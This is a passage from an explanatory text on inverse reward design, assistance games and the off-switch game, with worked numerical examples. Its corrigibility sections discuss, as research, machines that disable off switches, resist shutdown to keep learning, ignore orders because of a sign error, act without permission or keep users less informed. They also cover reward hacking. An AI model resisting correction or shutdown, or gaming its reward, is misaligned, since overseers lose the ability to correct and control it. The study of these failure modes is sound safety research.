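This is the normalizing constant from maximum-entropy IRL, and it gives the method a simple interpretation. Rob works out what it would do in the training environment under Alice's proxy, pretends that she demonstrated that behavior β times, and runs IRL on the pretend demonstrations. The more Rob trusts her as a designer, the more demonstrations it pretends to have seen. A referee for NIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, called this interpretation a pleasant surprise, according to the reviews on NIPS's *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) page. But the shortcut loses some information. The grass example has only two routes, so the shortcut gives 88% regardless of how many of the possible proxies lead to the path.

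### Why uncertainty is not enough

Suppose the lava weight is equally likely to be −10, 0 or +10, and training has not changed those probabilities. Rob must choose between a 4-step path over one lava cell and an 8-step detour, where each step has a reward of −1.

| Lava weight | Path over lava | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −14 | −8 |
| 0 | −4 | −8 |
| +10 | +6 | −8 |
| Average | −4 | −8 |
| Worst case | −14 | −8 |

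If Rob maximizes the average, it crosses the lava, just as it would have done by following Alice's proxy to the letter. Its posterior is perfectly honest and makes no difference, because, as Russell pointed out, an uncertain goal then reduces to its average. To benefit from its uncertainty, Rob needs a rule that takes the spread into account. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a sample of weights from the posterior and choose the route that does best under the worst weights in the sample:

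best route = argmax over routes of (min over sampled w of w · φ(route))

Under this rule, Rob compares −14 with −8 and takes the detour.

A milder form of risk-averse planning subtracts some multiple of the standard deviation from the average. The standard deviation for the lava path is about 8.2, so any multiple above one half makes Rob go around. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this rule, with a multiple of two, to a small grid containing one tile of unknown reward, and its agent also goes around the tile.

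A cautious planner can also fail if it ignores its own uncertainty. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) describes a simulated car that knows its reward but has to estimate its chance of crashing. The direct route takes 91 steps and crosses 12 hazard cells, each with a 1.2% chance of a crash, or about 13.5% in total. The safe detour takes 136 steps. A risk-averse planner that relied on a single best estimate of the danger drove into the hazard when it had little data. A planner that planned for the highest plausible crash probability was safe however little data it had.

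Rob's choice depends heavily on the prior. The worst-case planner would cross the lava if the worst possible lava weight were −3, and it would cross even with a possible weight of −10 if the detour took 15 steps. If the three possible weights were −30, 0 and +10, the average would be −6.7, and even a robot that maximizes the average would go around. Another NIPS referee asked what to do about the prior, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say only that it has to give some probability to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. Language models may offer part of an answer, since their training text includes a great deal about what people find dangerous. In one failed run in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent in a lava gridworld tried to go around the lava but miscounted the columns. Such background knowledge is less likely to help with a hazard nobody has written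 about.

Averaging is still a natural way to transfer behavior to new environments when catastrophe isn't a concern. Lazzati and Metelli (2026), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, similarly use the center of the set of rewards that fit an expert's demonstrations. The center of the three lava weights above is zero.

### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested IRD in a gridworld they call Lavaland, where Rob can move in four directions. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The researchers measured the share of runs in which Rob touched lava, and compared a robot that took the proxy literally with robots that used IRD and worst-case planning. There were four conditions:

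1. Side effects. Rob's sensors can recognize all four types of terrain (dirt, grass, lava and the target), but there is no lava in training, so the proxy's lava weight has never been put to the test.
2. Reward hacking. Rob has two sensors, which always agree in training. At test time, lava looks like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other.
3. Raw observations. No feature indicates lava. Each cell produces 50 numbers, drawn from a distribution that depends on its terrain. The researchers took 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target cells and fitted a linear formula to the rewards they wanted, which were +0.1 for dirt, −0.2 for grass and +1 for the target.
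4. Classifier. The observations are the same, but a classifier first labels every cell as dirt, grass or target, and the proxy rewards the label.

In the first two conditions, the IRD robots touched lava less often than the literal robot. In the second, a reward that relies on one sensor explains Alice's proxy as well as a reward that relies on the other, so the worst-case planner goes only to targets that both sensors recognize. The results for raw observations were similar, even though Rob had no concept of lava. Some formulas that fit dirt, grass and target cells happen to give lava a low score. These are about as likely as the one Alice wrote, so the worst-case planner accounts for them when choosing a route.

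All the methods did worse in the classifier condition. When a map has many lava cells, the classifier is likely to label at least one of them a target, and the literal robot then heads for it. IRD had trouble because Rob's behavior in training depended on the labels, while the candidate rewards were linear formulas over the 50 raw numbers. The inference had to find a formula that reproduced that behavior and also work out how uncertain the formula was. This is discouraging because the classifier condition is the closest of the four to the story of Alice and her vision system.

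No person designed any of the proxies in Lavaland. The researchers chose them at random in the first two conditions and set the target values themselves in the others. One NIPS referee wanted to see IRD tested on a realistic task with a human-written reward. The experiments do show that the mechanism works when its assumptions hold, including that Rob knows which environment Alice had in mind.

### The worst case compared with what?

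Worst-case planning has a technical weakness. Rewards are relative, so subtracting a reference route's reward from every route's reward should not change the robot's choice. It doesn't when the robot maximizes the average reward, but it can when the robot plans for the worst case. Suppose Rob measures rewards relative to the path over the lava. That path then scores zero whatever the lava weight is, while the detour scores +6, −4 or −14. The detour's worst case is −14, so Rob, planning for the worst case, chooses the path over the lava.

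A reference point that seems natural to the programmer can therefore reverse the robot's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points. The first gives the starting position a value of zero, which makes the robot tend to stay where it is when it is very unsure. The second uses the average feature totals from training, which steers the robot toward repeating what it would have done in training. The third compares each route with all the other available routes under the same weights. The training totals worked best in Lavaland, probably because the test maps were so similar to the training maps. The researchers expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

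The planner can find the worst weights once for the whole route or separately for each step. Finding them at each step is more pessimistic, since the first cell can score badly under one set of weights and the second under another. It was also considerably more reliable. A whole-route planner is fully cautious only if a single sampled set of weights gives every kind of risky cell a low reward, and a limited sample may not contain such a set.

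### Asking about second-best rewards

A robot that plans for the worst case avoids anything unfamiliar, including good things. In the worked example, the lava cell was as likely to be worth +10 as −10, and Rob gave up the chance of +10 to avoid the risk of −10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same point with the example of a giant pot of gold, and suggest that the robot ask its designer follow-up questions.

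*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) works out which questions to ask. In its example, Alice is writing a reward for a program that buys her flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She starts with a penalty for price, sees the program choose a bad $6 flight, and adds a penalty for layovers. The program then picks the $7 nonstop daytime flight she wanted, so she makes no more changes. But she forgot to penalize overnight flights, and the program buys one the next time it shops for her.

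Ordinary IRD can't solve this, because it learns from the finished reward only that the $7 flight was the best one available. Active IRD asks Alice to choose from a small set of reward functions, none of which needs to be good. Here, one would make the program buy the $6 flight, and the other would make it buy an $8 daytime flight. She chooses the second, and the program infers that she dislikes flying overnight. Comparing poor options can reveal more than identifying the best one, because a perfectly rational designer considering three rewards has three possible favorites but six possible rankings.

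The program chooses the question with the highest expected information gain, which is its uncertainty about Alice's answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the true reward were known. Subtracting the second part keeps the program from choosing questions that she would answer at random. A question can ask her to choose from a short list of complete reward functions, or to set one or two weights, perhaps with a slider, while the others stay fixed.

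Mindermann and colleagues tested this with simulated designers on a navigation task and a flight-buying task with 100 flights and 20 features. After as few as five answers, small questions led to better performance in new environments than full IRD, even when the questions were chosen at random. Actively chosen questions performed substantially better than random ones.

They also made progress on another limit of the original work, which considered only rewards that are weighted sums of features. For instance, if Rob's features were the red, green and blue values of each cell, a weighted sum probably couldn't capture Alice's preferences about terrain. Active IRD could ask about simple weighted sums and still infer a true reward with hundreds of terms for interactions between features, because the inference uses only the behavior that each reward produces. When the program wrongly assumed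 that the true reward was a simple weighted sum, it became very confident and performed badly.

Active IRD still doesn't help with lava. If a feature is absent from the training environment, its weight doesn't affect behavior there, so no answer can reveal that weight. Mindermann and colleagues suggest designing environments that contain the missing features. Risk-averse batch IRD, a later variant, combines small questions, cautious planning and a series of new environments. In small gridworld simulations, it came close to the best possible performance after about 30 updates, while active IRD in one environment needed about 50. It could also learn about features that first appeared in later batches. While the reward was still uncertain, the cautious planner scored lower on average than an ordinary one, but its results varied less.

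### One environment at a time

Another way to fill the gaps is to get more rewards from the designer. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, start from a common frustration, which is that adjusting a reward to fix a robot's behavior in one environment often breaks it in another. They let the designer write a separate reward for each environment and treat all of them as evidence about one true reward:

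P(w | p₁, …, pₙ) ∝ P(w) × P(p₁ | w) × … × P(pₙ | w)

Each factor is the IRD formula for one environment. The proxies can contradict one another because each only has to produce good behavior in its own environment.

These tests involved real people, unlike the earlier ones. In the first study, 30 participants recruited online used sliders to tune rewards for five small maps, either one map at a time or all five together. The researchers showed them the route the robot should take, so the results could be compared with a correct answer. A second study used a robot arm that had to move around a person and some fragile objects. Across the two studies, working on one environment at a time took 51% less time on average, and participants rated it much easier. In new environments, the robot's regret, meaning the true reward it lost compared with the best possible behavior, was 70% lower. In follow-up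 studies that varied the number and difficulty of the environments, the advantages shrank to 26% less time and 44% less regret.

The method helped most when each environment contained only some of the relevant features, as real places usually do. But the robots in these studies planned with the average of the posterior, so they would have had no protection against something missing from every environment. The formula also assumes that the designer's mistakes in different environments are independent, but a designer who forgets about overnight flights in one environment will probably forget about them in the others.

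### Mistakes with a pattern

The Boltzmann model allows for designers who make random mistakes, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognize that real mistakes may be systematic. One source of systematic error is that people choose among the options they notice. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive, flashy packet of peanuts without noticing the cheaper, larger packet in dull wrapping. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

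A person's choice set is the set of options they actually chose from. Freedman and colleagues studied how much harm it does when a robot assumes the wrong choice set. They simulated people demonstrating routes through four gridworlds with lava, and gave the robot a choice set that was too small, too large or only partly overlapping with the real one. Regret here is the true reward lost compared with a robot that knew the real choice set, so negative regret means the mistake helped.

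| Robot's assumed choice set | Did the person have the best option? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Too small | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too large | Yes | −0.04 |
| Partly overlapping | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too large | No | 0.23 |
| Partly overlapping | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so the mistake usually did no damage. The high average in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret, the worst of which reached 24.7. In one example, the person had only two terrible routes available and chose the one with slightly less lava. The robot's assumed set also included several shorter routes with less lava, so the person appeared to have chosen the worst option, and the robot concluded that people like long routes through lava.

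Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should assume a large choice set when in doubt, which makes this reversal less likely. They tested only demonstrations, but they point out that written rewards have the same weakness, because nobody records which other rewards the designer considered. In the grass example, if every proxy that occurred to Alice would have sent Rob along the dirt path, her choice gives no evidence about grass, and the probability that she minds it should stay at 50%. If Rob wrongly thinks that half of her options would have led across the grass, it will raise that probability to 88%.

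Designers also tend to reward things that are only useful as steps toward something else. Van Roy (2025) gives an example in *Reward Learning*, a set of Stanford lecture notes. Suppose a machine earns 20 points each time it reaches a goal, and each attempt takes about 100 steps of waiting and then one step in an intermediate stage, where it loses 1 point. Repeating this cycle earns about 0.19 points per step. A designer pleased to see the machine reach the intermediate stage might write +1 for it instead of −1. The machine can then collect a point at every step by staying there, so it never reaches the goal, and its true reward is −1 per step. Van Roy also recounts a real case from 2017, in which an agent learned to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from people's judgments of short clips. It climbed the ladder that leads to a key and stayed at the top.

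IRD can cope with this kind of mistake if Alice watches Rob in training and corrects the reward. If she doesn't, Rob will work out what behavior the faulty reward leads to in the training environment, assume that she approved of that behavior, and infer that she likes robots to stand on ladders.

### Recent descendants

Recent work has mostly taken up the ideas behind IRD and left the original algorithm alone. The closest current relative of IRD with worst-case planning comes from Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. They do without a model of the designer. They start with a reference policy, such as the way people already run a system, and assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r across the situations this policy encounters. They then train a new policy to do as well as possible under the worst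 reward that has this correlation. Apart from constants, this means maximizing

rJ − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − J²)

where J is the new policy's average proxy reward and χ² measures how far the situations it encounters differ from those the reference policy encounters. With r = 0.9, the proxy reward has a weight of 0.9 and the penalty for departing from familiar situations a weight of 0.44. With r = 0.3, the weights are 0.3 and 0.95, so a machine with a poor proxy stays close to what people already do. In situations the reference policy never encounters, the correlation imposes no limit, and the worst-case reward can be arbitrarily bad. That is how a cautious robot should regard lava. The method also deals with the zero point, because it rescales every reward so that the reference policy scores zero.

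Liu and colleagues tested the method on simulated traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and tomato watering, and on training a language model from human feedback. It consistently achieved better worst-case results than an earlier method that also penalizes departures from the reference policy. A version that assumed the true reward was a weighted sum of known features did even better when the list of features was right, but its performance fell when the true reward depended on unlisted features. The remaining difficulty is that there is no principled way to set r. The researchers chose values from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin.

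*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) is closer to active IRD. It tracks the whole region of weights that fit what a person has said so far, and shrinks it by asking the person to compare options. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) extends the distinction between proxy and true reward to the instructions people give AI agents. A prompt leaves out requirements the user took for granted and alternatives the user has already rejected, so an agent can follow it literally and still defeat its purpose. The designer may also be an AI agent, like the one described in *RDA* (2026), which writes reward functions from instructions. To apply IRD to such a reward, a robot would need a model of the AI designer's mistakes, which may not resemble Alice's.

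In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) raise a more basic doubt about how much any written or learned reward can convey. They consider objectives that score only outcomes, and a machine that is extremely good at achieving them. A very capable robot with a slightly wrong objective can cause a catastrophe, while a robot that moves at random will fall over harmlessly. They prove that, under certain conditions, a designer would have to supply an impractically large amount of information to specify an objective safe enough for such a capable machine. They also show that limiting the machine's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results.

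An IRD robot that averages over its posterior optimizes another fixed objective, so the proof should apply to it where those conditions hold. The proof may also apply to worst-case planning over whole routes, because each outcome still receives a fixed score, its reward under the worst candidate. That score could be safe if some candidates rate unfamiliar outcomes badly enough. The robot would then stay close to familiar outcomes and give up many of the benefits that a very capable machine might bring.

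## The hotel booking and the off switch: why an uncertain machine would defer

A cautious robot gives up less if it can ask someone. In inverse reward design, the designer has finished writing the reward function by the time the robot reaches the lava, and in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the driver ignores the machine watching. In the assistance game, the person and the machine act in the same environment at the same time, so the person can teach, the machine can ask, and each can react to what the other does.

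### Two players with one reward

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build the game from these parts:

- a set of world states, with probabilities of moving between them that depend on what both players do;
- a set of actions for the human and another for the robot;
- a set of possible reward parameters θ, such as the weights on minutes and metres of grass;
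- a reward R(s, a, a′; θ) for human action a and robot action a′ in state s, which both players earn;
- a starting distribution over states and θ, which both players know;
- a discount factor.

Only the human learns θ at the start. At each step, both see the state, choose an action and see what the other did. The robot earns the reward but never sees its value, which would help it infer θ. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximizes the expected total reward.

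When two players have private information, finding the best pair of policies is extremely hard in general, because each player has to reason about everything the other might have seen. In an assistance game, the only private information is θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this reduces the problem to planning for a single agent that can't observe everything. With 100 world states and 10 candidate rewards, that agent faces 1,000 possible situations. The robot needs to remember only the current state and its posterior over θ, not the history of the game. Exact solutions are still infeasible for all but very small problems, and the proof assumes the players agreed on their strategies beforehand, which people and robots rarely do.

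### Why a watched person should teach

IRL assumes that people do their tasks efficiently, but making a cup of coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot about coffee. It would be better to show the robot where the spare coffee is and what to do if the pot stays on the hot plate too long, and to let it ask about the button with the steam symbol.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a numerical example. A human makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially treats every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

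Suppose θ = 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1, so if she ignored the robot she would make two staples. A robot that expects people to ignore it would then conclude that θ is below 0.5, use the average of that range, 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that she values them equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on the items she makes herself but gains 4.1 on the robot's. Her best policy is to make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55, whereas someone who ignored the robot would do so only at 0.5.

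The same thing happened in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen reward functions. An efficient demonstrator went straight to the place with the highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned little about other places. A teaching demonstrator also visited other good places, and the robot then lost less reward when it acted alone. The robot used ordinary maximum-entropy IRL, so it benefited from the teaching even though its algorithm didn't assume the human was teaching. It learned best when it assumed the human was slightly unreliable because, as with the drivers, too many reward functions fit perfectly rational behavior.

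Whether robots should expect to be taught is a harder question. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a person and a robot who take turns to build a shape out of four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. If the person wants an L, the next block can go on top or at the side, but for the other shape it has to go at the side. The robot starts out 75% sure that she wants the L. She wants the other shape, so she puts a block at the side. If the robot assumes she is just doing the task and not teaching, it reasons that someone who wanted the L would have made this move half the time. Its probability for the other shape rises only from 25% to 40%, so it finishes the L. Putting her block on top would also have led to an L, so she has no way to prevent it.

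A robot that expects teaching instead reasons that someone who wanted the L would have put the block on top, because that would have made the goal clear, so a block at the side must mean the other shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that in a certain class of games, this kind of reasoning reveals the goal in a single move. But the robot will be wrong if the person wanted the L and put her block at the side without thinking about it. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that in any game with shared payoffs, a robot that doesn't expect teaching but gets it does better than one that expects teaching but doesn't get it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that expecting teaching at least makes a robot more responsive to what people do. So far, they have tested this only on the blocks.

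### Booking a hotel

Switching a machine off is the most important correction a person can make. In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing imagined people keeping control of intelligent machines by turning off the power at strategic moments. But a machine with a fixed goal has a reason to prevent this, even if it has no instinct for self-preservation. Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, which can't do so if it is switched off.

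Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, turn this problem into a small assistance game. A robot is considering an action worth U to the human, who knows U. The robot doesn't, and it has three options:

- act at once, perhaps by disabling its off switch, which is worth U;
- propose the action and wait, in which case the human either lets it go ahead, for U, or switches it off, for 0;
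- switch itself off, for 0.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) examines in detail an example from Russell's *Human Compatible*, in which Rob, a personal assistant, is thinking of booking Alice an expensive hotel. Rob believes that the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to +60, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice likes the idea, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average, and a 40% chance that she says no, which is worth 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. The extra 8 comes from avoiding bad bookings, which make up 40% of cases and have an average value of −20.

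Asking helps only because Alice's answer depends on what the hotel is worth to her. If she said yes at random 60% of the time, waiting would be worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, less than the 10 Rob expects from booking at once, so he should book. Similarly, a robot has no reason to leave itself exposed to lightning, which is just as likely to strike when the robot is doing something useful as when it is doing harm.

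### The theorem

Let Δ be the value of waiting minus the value of the robot's best alternative. In the hotel example, Δ is 8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative if the human lets the action go ahead exactly when U is at least zero. If the robot also assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative, Δ is positive and waiting is the only best choice. The proof closely resembles a classic result in decision theory, that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average.

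The argument for deferring assumes that the robot's goal is exactly the human's, that asking has no downside, that there is only one decision to make, and that the robot maximizes expected value. Neth points out that risk-sensitive machines may have reason to avoid information, because it might mislead them. If Rob used the worst-case planning from Lavaland, for example, it would value the booking at −40. Given any chance that Alice might approve a bad hotel by mistake, it would value waiting below zero too. It would therefore switch itself off, which is safe but leaves Alice without a hotel.

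Neth adds that the classic result applies only to an agent that is certain it will update its probabilities correctly. Exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general, so a realistic machine could not be certain it will do so.

### When Alice makes mistakes

Suppose Alice gives the wrong answer with probability e, whatever the hotel is worth. Asking is then worth

0.6(1 − e) × 30 − 0.4e × 20 = 18 − 26e

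This is better than booking at once as long as e is below 8/26, or about 31%. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, derive a general formula for any belief about U, with separate error rates for good and bad proposals. If Alice never approves a bad hotel, Rob should ask unless she turns down more than 44% of the good ones. If her only mistake is approving bad hotels, asking is never worse than booking, because even if she approves everything, Rob still has an expected value of 10, the same as booking at once.

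Real people probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Suppose Alice is Boltzmann-rational with β = 0.1. She approves a hotel worth 10 to her 73% of the time and one worth 30 about 95% of the time. Averaged over all possible hotels, she is wrong about 14% of the time, but asking her is still worth 16.5. If her error rate were 14% regardless of the stakes, asking her would be worth only 14.4.

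Sometimes the robot shouldn't defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to offer the passenger an off switch. The car's objective is clear, and the toddler's decision would add very little information about it.

### Fully updated deference

Rob's reason to ask weakens quickly as Rob becomes more confident. In the table, the range of possible values stays 100 wide but moves upward from row to row. The second row is Neth's example, and the other rows use the same calculation.

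| Possible value of the hotel | Book at once | Ask Alice | Asking pays if her error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| −1 to 99 | 49 | 49.005 | 0.01% |

In the second row, an error rate of 2% is enough for Rob to book without asking. Neth notes that hearing Alice's answer would still do Rob no harm if it could then do as it liked. It would book the hotel whatever she said. Deferring means giving up the freedom to ignore her answer, so a machine can value learning about people's preferences and still not let them overrule it.

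One could reply that Rob is right not to ask when it is almost certainly correct about the hotel. Neth agrees, provided that Rob's starting probabilities are reasonable. But the off-switch game was attractive because it seemed to spare designers from specifying the right reward function, and specifying the right starting probabilities is presumably just as hard.

The table also depends on the assumption that the worst outcomes are mild. Suppose Rob is 99% sure that an action is worth 50 but sees a 1% chance that it is worth −10,000. Acting at once is worth about −50 on average. Asking is worth 49.5 if Alice is always right, and it remains the best option until her error rate reaches about 33%. A confident machine can still have a strong reason to ask if it assigns enough probability to disaster.

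The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky's organization, has raised a more general objection, called the problem of fully updated deference. Rob defers because Alice knows something it doesn't, but it could also learn what she wants by reading her emails or studying her past trips. Once it has learned everything it can, her answer adds nothing, and Rob goes ahead as if it had a fixed goal. If it foresees this, it may have a reason to resist being switched off now, so that it can finish learning and then act. For example, if Alice errs 5% of the time, asking about the first hotel is worth 16.7, while disabling the switch, learning the hotel's exact value to her and then deciding is worth 18. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their game, in which the human's decision about the switch is the only source of information.

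The standard reply is that if Rob has correctly learned what Alice wants, she loses nothing when it ignores a mistaken order. The danger is a machine that is confident and wrong. In a comment on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (2022), his study with Rachel Freedman, Adam Gleave describes a machine convinced that you love vanilla ice cream. If you ask for chocolate, it may decide that you are just embarrassed about your plain tastes. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), which explains the dispute between MIRI and Russell's center at Berkeley, describes a machine that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favorite color and is uncertain only about which color that is.

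The objection and the reply both make safety depend on whether the machine's learning would lead it to the truth. The reply is reassuring if designers can ensure this, but people mainly want an off switch for cases where designers have failed to.

### A minus sign

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how small such a failure can be. A robot can take a safe option worth 1 or a gamble worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the gamble is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus, so the robot believes the gamble is worth either 2 or 54.

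The faulty robot is still uncertain about θ and believes that the human is right at least 99% of the time. But it rates the gamble above the safe option for either value of θ, so no order can change its choice. It loses 50 in 5% of all cases, or 2.5 on average. The payoff in the other cases is never more than 2, so the human would be better off without the robot, whatever orders she gives. A shutdown command worth 0 wouldn't help, because the robot expects to get at least 2 by ignoring it.

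If engineers hard-code the robot to obey the shutdown command, the human can order the safe option and shut the robot down if it disobeys, which is worth 0.9 on average. But the robot may find a way to avoid the situations in which the command works. Carey considers two remedies. A large reward for shutting down makes the robot shut down even when it is working properly. A reward exactly equal to what the robot would have received by carrying on is better, but it works only if avoiding the switch would reduce the robot's reward. If the robot could use the switch's parts for something else, it would have a small reason to take the switch apart.

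Carey chose the numbers to make the game a losing one, so they don't show how often such errors would happen. Gleave also points out that any method can fail if someone implements it wrongly, although some are more fragile than others. Carey proposes making the shutdown mechanism depend on as little as possible. It should be a small module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that still works when the reward function and the starting probabilities are wrong. The rest of the system should also have no incentive to remove it, which is hard to achieve, as the remedies above show.

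### Should robots be obedient?

Perfect obedience would avoid some of these problems, but an obedient robot also follows mistaken orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that treats orders as evidence of what the human wants. If the second robot's model is right, it never does worse on average, because it can use all the earlier orders to spot a mistaken one. The best possible robot obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. In simulations, disobedience eventually helped more when the human was less rational, but the advantage took longer to appear because the orders were less informative.

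This advantage can disappear when the robot's list of features is incomplete. Suppose a delivery robot has no feature for grass and its owner keeps ordering it to go around the lawn. The robot can't explain these orders as a preference, so it will tend to treat them as mistakes. In the simulations, robots with missing features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that simply followed orders. Robots with irrelevant extra features were more obedient than necessary but still did better than the robot that simply followed orders. Milli and colleagues conclude that it is much safer to give a robot too many features than too few.

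The choice of algorithm also affects obedience. A robot that ignores any starting beliefs and uses the weights that make the human's orders most probable is at least as likely to obey the first order as any other robot of this kind. Its behavior doesn't depend on the value of β it assumes, so designers don't need to know exactly how reliable people are, as long as the Boltzmann formula is right.

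Milli and colleagues use this to build a test for missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether weights fitted to each order alone would have led it to take the same action. If its list of features is complete, the actions should nearly always match. If they often don't, the robot obeys every order from then on. This helped in the simulations, but Carey describes a robot that would pass the test and still be dangerous. Its software treats a good action and a bad one as the same. Whenever the human orders the good one, the robot predicts her order correctly, but once the test is over it carries out the bad one.

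In the long term, Milli and colleagues favor robots that decide intelligently when to obey, but they want robots to err on the side of obedience until the models are better.

### When the robot knows more

In the original game, Alice knows everything relevant that Rob knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, a woman asks an AI assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code is worth:

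| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, its question gives her no information about the code. Her best policy is then to say no on version 1.0 and yes on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. They can do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. She then knows that a question means modern code, and the average rises to 1.75. Both players are perfectly rational and want the same thing, yet under the best policy the assistant sometimes acts without permission.

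If either player knows everything the other knows, that player can make all the decisions. But Garber and colleagues found that giving the human more information, or the assistant less, can reduce deference. In one example, a woman who can see only the first digit of her version number gets the best results from an assistant that always asks. When she can see the whole number, the best assistant sometimes acts without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Letting the assistant send her a short message can also reduce deference, although if it can tell her everything it knows, it never needs to act alone.

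These results assume she understands why the assistant is asking. If she doesn't take that into account, more information can leave her worse off, so an assistant built to help her may have a reason to keep her less informed.

Freedman and Gleave relax other assumptions. If the game has 100 rounds and Alice tells Rob to shut down after its first proposal, Rob learns that the proposal was bad but stays on because it might have a good idea later. They solve this by letting Alice say "wait" as well as "shut down", so that an order to shut down means she doesn't want any of its ideas. People are also bad at evaluating long plans, which gives Rob more reason to overrule her. Rob could ask about one small step at a time, but then the questions become a nuisance. If each question reduces Alice's utility by 1, it is worth asking about the first hotel in the table above but not the second.

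The failures in Freedman and Gleave's examples were usually mild. The machine paused or looked for more information, and was unlikely to carry out a plan the human had just rejected. Freedman and Gleave suggest studying how close to full deference a machine needs to be. Carey's faulty robot shows that some failures are more serious.

### Uncertainty multiplied by reliability

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a formula that separates what uncertainty contributes from what the human contributes. If the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive to wait is

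Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|P(C)

Here π′ is how much Alice's chance of approving rises with each extra unit of value, and E[π′] is its average over the robot's belief. C is the event that she overrules what the robot would have done by itself. The second term is the value that would be lost if something random, such as lightning, overruled the robot equally often.

The robot's uncertainty and Alice's responsiveness are multiplied together, so neither can replace the other. A robot that is certain about U has no reason to wait, and neither does one that thinks her answers are unrelated to U. Designers could make σ² large by building a robot that doubts everything, but that robot would be less useful. In simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty did more harm when the robot had more actions to choose from, because it was then more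 likely to propose the wrong one.

A robot can overestimate or underestimate a person's responsiveness. If it overestimates Alice's, it will let her make some mistakes and may draw false conclusions from them. If it underestimates hers, it may ignore her when she is right to switch it off. The second error is much worse when the machine is powerful, which supports the advice to err on the side of obedience.

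Neither term protects against Carey's minus sign. The robot in that example is very uncertain and trusts the human's judgment, but every reward it considers possible makes the gamble seem worthwhile. Uncertainty gives a machine a reason to defer only if it considers the possibility that it is making a terrible mistake. Designers can't be sure they have included that possibility, so they also need an off switch that works when it is missing.

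## A building assistant in Minecraft: assistance games at scale

The off-switch game has a single proposal, and the block-building game has only two possible shapes. Researchers kept assistance games about this small for years because they couldn't solve larger ones. Before 2025, most had no more than about ten possible goals, such as collecting lemons or gemstones on a small grid.

### Why the games stayed small

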